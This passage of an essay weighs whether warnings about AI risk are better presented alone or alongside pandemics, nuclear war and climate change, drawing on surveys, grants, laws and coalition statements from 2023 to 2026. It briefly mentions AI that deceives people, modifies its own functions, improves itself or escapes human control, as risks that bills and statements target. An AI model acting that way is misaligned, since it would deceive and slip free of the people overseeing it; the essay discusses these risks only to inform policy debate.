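No group read about extinction and present harms together, so the experiments didn't test a bundled message. The reported results also don't show whether headlines about present harms reduce concern about extinction, a question that matters more to someone campaigning on AI risk. Participants in the February experiment also rated the importance of other societal issues. This measure is the closest to testing the effect of bundling AI with other catastrophes, but the main article doesn't report its results.

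### Money, laws and expertise

An opinion survey can't show whether talk of extinction takes money or legislators' time away from work on present harms. Events in 2023 provided some evidence, because warnings about extinction suddenly became prominent that spring.

Organisations that work on AI's present harms did not lose their funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount nearly quadrupled. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on these harms.

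Attention to present harms also seems to have grown. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" increased after the spring of 2023, and critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender gained Twitter followers faster than before. The one sign of crowding out was that searches about copyright were somewhat lower when searches about extinction were higher, after adjusting for general interest in AI.

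None of this rules out distraction. Interest in all aspects of AI was growing after ChatGPT's release, and work on present harms might have grown even faster without the warnings about extinction. Some of the grants may also have been in preparation before the warnings began.

Governments differed on whether to address catastrophic risks from AI together with its present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered dangerous AI models as well as bias, fraud, privacy and workers. A few days later, Britain held an international AI Safety Summit at which three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects related to catastrophe. The organisers said other forums were better suited to present harms.

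In autumn 2025, California passed a law requiring large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In the same session, it passed another requiring operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. This suggests that a legislature can deal with both kinds of risk, at least if it passes hundreds of bills a year.

Britain is a better example of narrowing. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Staff who might have studied bias would now study threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But talk of extinction may have had little to do with the change. The government presented it as a turn towards national security, and it came less than a month after Donald Trump, who opposed much of the existing work on AI bias, returned to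 office.

### Which warnings about AI people prefer

Warnings about extinction may be a poor way to get people to act, even if they don't distract people from other harms. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues used a survey of 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and extinction.

Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact their representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

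Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children and then weapons. Messages about extinction scored lowest. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. A message's theme affected its score more than its style did.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at separating messages that people would all rate highly if they saw them one at a time. But it measures only relative preference. A simple score for a message is

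(times chosen as most motivating − times chosen as least motivating) / times shown.

If people pick a message as most motivating 40 times out of 100 and as least motivating 15 times, it scores 0.25. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores average about zero however persuasive the messages are. If messages about jobs would get 33 percent of people to sign a petition and all the others 30 percent, the jobs messages would probably score highest. They might also score highest if none of the messages would get anyone to sign.

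The survey recorded what people thought would make them act, not what they did. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The theme people find most motivating may therefore not produce the most letters to legislators. A better test would show each person one message and count how many people sign a real petition.

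Trippenbach and colleagues also have a stake in the results. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and the others work for a campaign agency and a policy organisation. They argue for starting with everyday harms, and they wrote the messages themselves. However, they have no obvious reason to make extinction look unpopular, because they want rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can matter a great deal. For example, a line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

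The 2026 polls only partly match this ranking. AP-NORC's respondents valued human control of AI about as highly as protecting workers, whereas in the message test jobs ranked first and extinction last. Both results can be right, because people in the poll could call both aims very important, while people in the message test had to choose. "Keeping AI under human control" is also milder than a warning that everyone may die, and many people may support the aim without believing the warning. Opinion may also have shifted in the year between them.

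In its survey of five countries, Seismic also identified a group it calls "World Guardians", who worry more than average about climate change and are also concerned about AI in warfare and politics. They vote and sign petitions more than most people, and 60 percent of them think there is too little regulation of AI. A talk that covers both climate change and AI might appeal to them, although Seismic didn't test one in the survey. Their worries may also share a source, such as their politics. If so, adding climate change to a message about AI would mostly attract people already inclined to agree with it.

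## Arguments for and against presenting AI risk as one of many crises

Nobody has tested whether mentioning other catastrophes helps or hurts a warning about AI risk, so campaigners have had to rely on argument and one another's experience. People who favor bundling mostly point to how AI is connected to other dangers and who might join the campaign, while those who favor presenting AI alone mostly point to how it differs from those dangers.

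### How AI could worsen other dangers

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI could help cause a catastrophe without escaping human control. By "risk factor" they mean something that makes the destruction of humanity more likely or harder to deal with, even if it could not destroy humanity by itself. War between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

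AI as it existed in 2022 could contribute to other catastrophes in several ways. Someone could use AI to design a pathogen. Social media algorithms that promote whatever holds people's attention could spread false claims about vaccines or the climate, making the public less willing to act on either. Countries racing to build better AI could come to see one another as military threats, which would raise the chance of a nuclear first strike. The same race could make AI itself more dangerous by tempting developers to skip safety work.

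If these links are real, a talk that leaves out pandemics and nuclear war leaves out part of the harm AI could do. But some of the links may be too small to matter. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training one language model produced 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, about a hundred-millionth of the world's yearly emissions from fossil fuels. Models have grown enormously since, but a speaker who says that AI worsens climate change still has to say by how much. The paper gives no probabilities for any of the links. It also deliberately leaves out the ways AI could help, so it can't show whether AI makes the other dangers worse overall. It finds no particular link between AI and asteroids or supervolcanoes, so it gives no reason to put AI on a list of everything that could go wrong.

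In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived. People who fear an accumulative catastrophe have good reason to present AI risk alongside other crises, because those crises are part of how the catastrophe happens. There is much less reason to do so if the main fear is a sudden takeover, which would not need a war or a pandemic to succeed.

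Explaining the links between AI and other crises may also change what people fear. A listener who learns that AI could help design a virus may decide that governments should guard laboratories and DNA suppliers, and never think about losing control of AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2026 recommendations also leave out loss of control.

### Rivalry as a shared cause

Several of the dangers also share a cause, which is competition between countries. In September 2026 President Trump said of the race with China that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Such rivalry also keeps nuclear arsenals large and makes it harder to agree on cutting emissions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that an AI arms race could draw attention and money away from other threats, as Covid did.

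Some people call this shared origin the "metacrisis", a term usually distinguished from "polycrisis", which refers to crises that worsen one another. Daniel Schmachtenberger is one of the term's best-known users and a founding member of the Consilience Project, which publishes essays on threats to civilisation. In a 2023 conversation with the energy analyst Nate Hagens, he argued that competing companies and countries have to adopt any technology that gives them an advantage, and that they leave everyone else to bear the damage. AI speeds up nearly everything they already do. On this view, even an AI that did exactly what its owners asked would be dangerous, because it would help them drill, fish and arm themselves faster.

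Schmachtenberger bundles the crises because he thinks this describes AI risk accurately, not because it persuades people. If he is right, presenting AI risk as a separate technical problem misdescribes it, and solving that problem would leave most of the danger in place.

Columbia Journalism Review reports that in 2020 John Mecklin, the editor in chief of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, saw disruptive technology, including AI, as a "threat multiplier" for nuclear war and climate change. He told the magazine in 2023 that experts disagree about whether superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will ever exist. Treating AI as a multiplier lets an editor warn that it might make nuclear war more likely without first settling that question.

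Blaming AI risk on rivalry makes ending the rivalry seem like the remedy, and nobody knows how to do that. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop most nuclear tests in 1963 and to limit some missiles in 1972, while remaining enemies. The agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards" that Representative Ro Khanna requested in September 2026 also does not require the two countries to stop competing. Listeners who come to believe that the whole economic system causes AI risk may think such an agreement is hardly worth the effort.

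### The 2023 statement on extinction

A speaker can also mention other catastrophes simply to convey how bad AI could be. The best-known example is the one-sentence statement released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Its signers said that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside" dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of the leading AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

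Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks gave reasons for comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He argued that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before Covid, so it was not too early to prepare for AI. He also argued that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, so they could do the same for AI.

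The statement proposed no policies. According to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), it was 22 words long because Hendrycks wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the risks and the remedies. He told Roose that a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message", so his worry was about listing too many remedies rather than about the two other threats mentioned in the statement.

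The preface to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* suggests why mentioning other threats may have seemed harmless. It says that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to show how many experts shared them. For that purpose, the comparison only had to show how serious the signers were, and AI didn't need to get more public attention than the other threats. The one-sentence statement was also easy to repeat, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament that September.

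Comparing AI to nuclear weapons may lead people to expect that AI is easier to inspect than it is. Governments can count warheads and detect uranium enrichment, whereas companies can copy an AI model as easily as any other software. A government could also give AI the same priority as engineered pandemics and still do almost nothing. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the philosopher Toby Ord's example of the UN convention against biological weapons, which had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

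Listing many catastrophes together may also make a warning sound like fiction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who feared that sensational science stories and films about the end of the world would make it hard to persuade people that real catastrophes could happen. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders made more modest comparisons, telling reporters that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. People can picture these disasters because they have happened, but neither comparison conveys the possibility of extinction.

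### Allies who disagree about everything else

Bundling might bring in people who already campaign on other dangers. Bill McKibben, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, signed the 2023 statement. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, asked him whether signing risked drawing attention away from climate change. McKibben replied that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier, and that he was "always hopeful that we might actually address one of these challenges" in time. People like McKibben know how to organise mass protests, which few AI researchers have done.

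Allies may expect a campaign on AI to support their own causes in return, and the allies' opponents may come to oppose the campaign. But a campaign can recruit allies without mentioning their causes, as campaigners on AI have done at least twice since 2023.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. A very broad coalition signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. A short preamble listed several worries, from lost jobs and freedoms to human extinction, but all of them were about AI, and the statement's only demand was the ban.

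The second example made an even narrower claim. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, declared that Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, is "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape control. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the signers included safety researchers, critics of AI's present harms, supporters of open-source AI and accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. Hendrycks, who also organised this statement, said that the signers "disagree on almost everything".

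The text doesn't call for slowing down AI, so an accelerationist could sign it. Adding a sentence about climate change would probably have lost some accelerationists and gained few other signatories, since McKibben signed anyway. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, who discussed threats to civilisation with Schmachtenberger on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2021, also signed. Someone who thinks all the crises are connected can still support a campaign about one company.

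A varied coalition doesn't guarantee results. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public the day after the coalition's statement and raised more than $81 billion, the largest such sale ever. The statement could hardly have stopped the sale in one day, so its failure to do so is little evidence of whether narrow claims work. A more serious doubt is whether the coalition could survive a specific proposal. The signers urged people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" but did not say how, and a bill to license AI developers would presumably divide them immediately.

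### Ranking, probability and neglect

One argument for presenting AI risk alone is that polls asking people to rank dangers put AI well below more familiar threats such as war and climate change. A speaker who lists all three may lead listeners to make the same comparison and rank AI last.

However, comparing catastrophes only by how likely they are may be a mistake. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing 8 million people and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing all 8 billion have the same expected toll of 800,000 deaths. By this reasoning, someone who thinks nuclear war is more likely than an AI catastrophe can still have good reason to act on AI.

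Price argued against critics who wanted to talk only about AI's present harms and not about extinction, and he concluded that people should study both together. He acknowledged that time and money are limited, but thought this favoured a combined approach because narrow specialists would waste some of both. His principle is less helpful to a committee choosing between hearings on AI and on nuclear war, since both could kill huge numbers of people.

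A list can also hide large differences in probability. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of such a catastrophe over the next century at about one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 from nuclear war. By these figures, AI is a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause one, so someone who accepts them should be uneasy about a sentence that presents the two as equals.

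Other forecasters see a much smaller gap. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, experts gave a median estimate of 3 percent for human extinction from AI by 2100 and 0.55 percent for extinction from nuclear war. People with excellent forecasting records estimated 0.38 percent for AI and 0.074 percent for nuclear war. Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, though the experts' estimates for each risk were more than seven times as high. A speaker listing several crises could include such figures, but explaining where they came from would take up much of the talk.

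In early 2025 the charity 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, while also publishing a lot on pandemics, nuclear war and other subjects. Its staff thought artificial general intelligence might plausibly arrive by 2030, that few people were working on the risks, and that there was still time to influence laws and norms. They kept their older material on other problems online but expected to promote it less.

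Now that 80,000 Hours has narrowed its focus to AI, a student who would have come to the site for advice on preventing pandemics, and later become interested in AI, may never visit it. But narrowing makes more sense for a career adviser than for most speakers. Few people can work full time on several threats, even if they worry about all of them, so an adviser eventually has to recommend one. The decision shows what some well-informed people thought would work, but it's too early to tell whether they were right.

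### Remedies and party politics

The most practical objection to bundling is that each danger needs its own remedies. Mandatory safety tests for AI, for example, would not reduce the number of nuclear warheads. But some limits on AI would reduce several dangers at once, and one American bill tries to take advantage of this overlap.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Roll Call reports that these traits include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify their own functions. The bill therefore deals with AI-designed pathogens and loss of control in the same way, by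 stopping anyone from building the systems. Its penalties of up to 20 years in prison resemble those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office.

A bill with many parts gives opponents more to attack. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the first precursor trait in the bill is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Because the sponsors say that today's models can automate research, the article concludes that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. It also ridicules the new department in the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants a treaty to end the race with China, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse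 the ban.

#### Three proposals from progressives

Bundling AI risk with other issues can also associate it with one party. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction of AI data centers. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) says the halt would last until AI was safe, workers shared in its economic gains, and it did not raise electricity prices or destroy the environment. Each condition might attract supporters, such as people with a data center planned nearby. But a Republican worried about losing control of AI would have to accept much of a progressive program to get a law that guards against that.

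The September bill left out the conditions on wages, electricity and the environment, but it was still tied to party politics because its sponsors were still two of the best-known progressives in Congress. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives saw the ban as a priority for Democrats who might run for president. The Associated Press said the ban was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, in a report Fortune published as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

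In November Casar told a podcast that an even narrower proposal, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI), would be an important priority for the next Congress and might win Republican support. In eight months, progressives had gone from a proposal about safety, jobs, electricity and the environment to one about a single technical process. Casar evidently expects a narrower demand to win more votes, but nobody knows yet whether it will.

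There are two replies to the worry about parties. First, a party that controls Congress can pass a package almost alone, as Democrats did with the 2022 climate law, and may do so more eagerly if the package includes its favourite causes. Second, AI is not yet identified with either party. Sanders attended a conference on AI with Bannon the week before introducing the September bill. But tying AI to climate change now might give it a party identity that it has so far mostly lacked.

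### When a larger audience makes up for less attention

Whether bundling increases attention to AI risk depends partly on how many extra people it attracts and how many of them take up the issue. The following numbers are invented to illustrate what a campaigner would need to know.

Suppose 200 people would attend a talk on AI alone, and 15 percent of them (30 people) would then join an AI safety group. A talk on AI, pandemics and nuclear war would attract the same 200 people and some newcomers. The speaker would have less time to explain AI, so only 8 percent of the original 200 (16 people) would join. The newcomers would come mainly for the other subjects, so only 4 percent of them would join.

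Bundling loses 14 of the original recruits, and it takes 14 / 0.04 = 350 newcomers to replace them. With 300 newcomers, the group gains 28 members instead of 30. With 500, it gains 36. In general, bundling gains if

M × r > C × (p − q),

where M is the number of newcomers, r the share of them who take up AI, C the size of the original audience, and p and q the shares of that audience who take it up after the AI talk and the bundled talk.

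Whether bundling gains recruits overall depends on numbers that campaigners rarely measure. If explaining how AI could help someone design a virus keeps the share of the original audience who join at 12 percent, bundling needs only 150 newcomers. If only 1 percent of newcomers join, it needs 1,400. If mentioning other threats doesn't put off any of the original audience, even one new recruit is a gain.

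All of this measures success only by how many people take up AI risk. Some of the newcomers might join a group that works on pandemics instead, and a foundation concerned with all three threats would count that as a success. A talk that fails to recruit anyone for an AI safety group can therefore still achieve what the foundation paid for.

### When the goal is a specific law

A campaigner who wants a particular law, such as one requiring safety tests before companies release powerful AI systems, needs more than general concern. Suppose half of the people who join after the AI talk write to a legislator about the bill, which produces 15 letters. The bundled talk leaves less time to explain the bill, so only a quarter of those who join write, and the talk must recruit 60 people to produce 15 letters. The original audience supplies 16. If 4% of newcomers join, recruiting the other 44 takes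 1,100 newcomers, more than three times as many as the bundled talk needed to match the AI talk's number of new members.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about AI's everyday harms will create demand for laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. This would bundle AI's catastrophic risks with its everyday harms instead of with other catastrophes. But legislators might respond to the worries people mention and pass a law on chatbots for children that does nothing about losing control of AI.

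A law also needs votes from particular people. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of its 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. In the next example, also invented, Party A has 48 seats and Party B has 52.

| Bill | Votes from Party A | Votes from Party B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety tests | 38 | 24 | 62 |
| AI safety tests and climate measures | 46 | 9 | 55 |
| AI safety tests and screening of DNA orders | 40 | 25 | 65 |

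Adding climate measures wins eight votes in Party A and loses 15 in Party B. In a campaign to raise general concern, that fall from 62 to 55 percent might be acceptable in exchange for more enthusiastic supporters, but here it defeats the bill. Adding screening of DNA orders, which both parties like in this example, gains three votes that the bill didn't need.

Bundling could just as easily help a bill pass. If a bill on AI safety tests had only 57 of the 60 votes it needed, and three undecided senators wanted money for pandemic preparedness, adding that money would pass the bill. A campaigner who is a few votes short needs to know what those few senators want, even if the addition would make no difference to the public. Nobody has to mention the addition in speeches about AI, and the senators it wins over need not be worried about AI.
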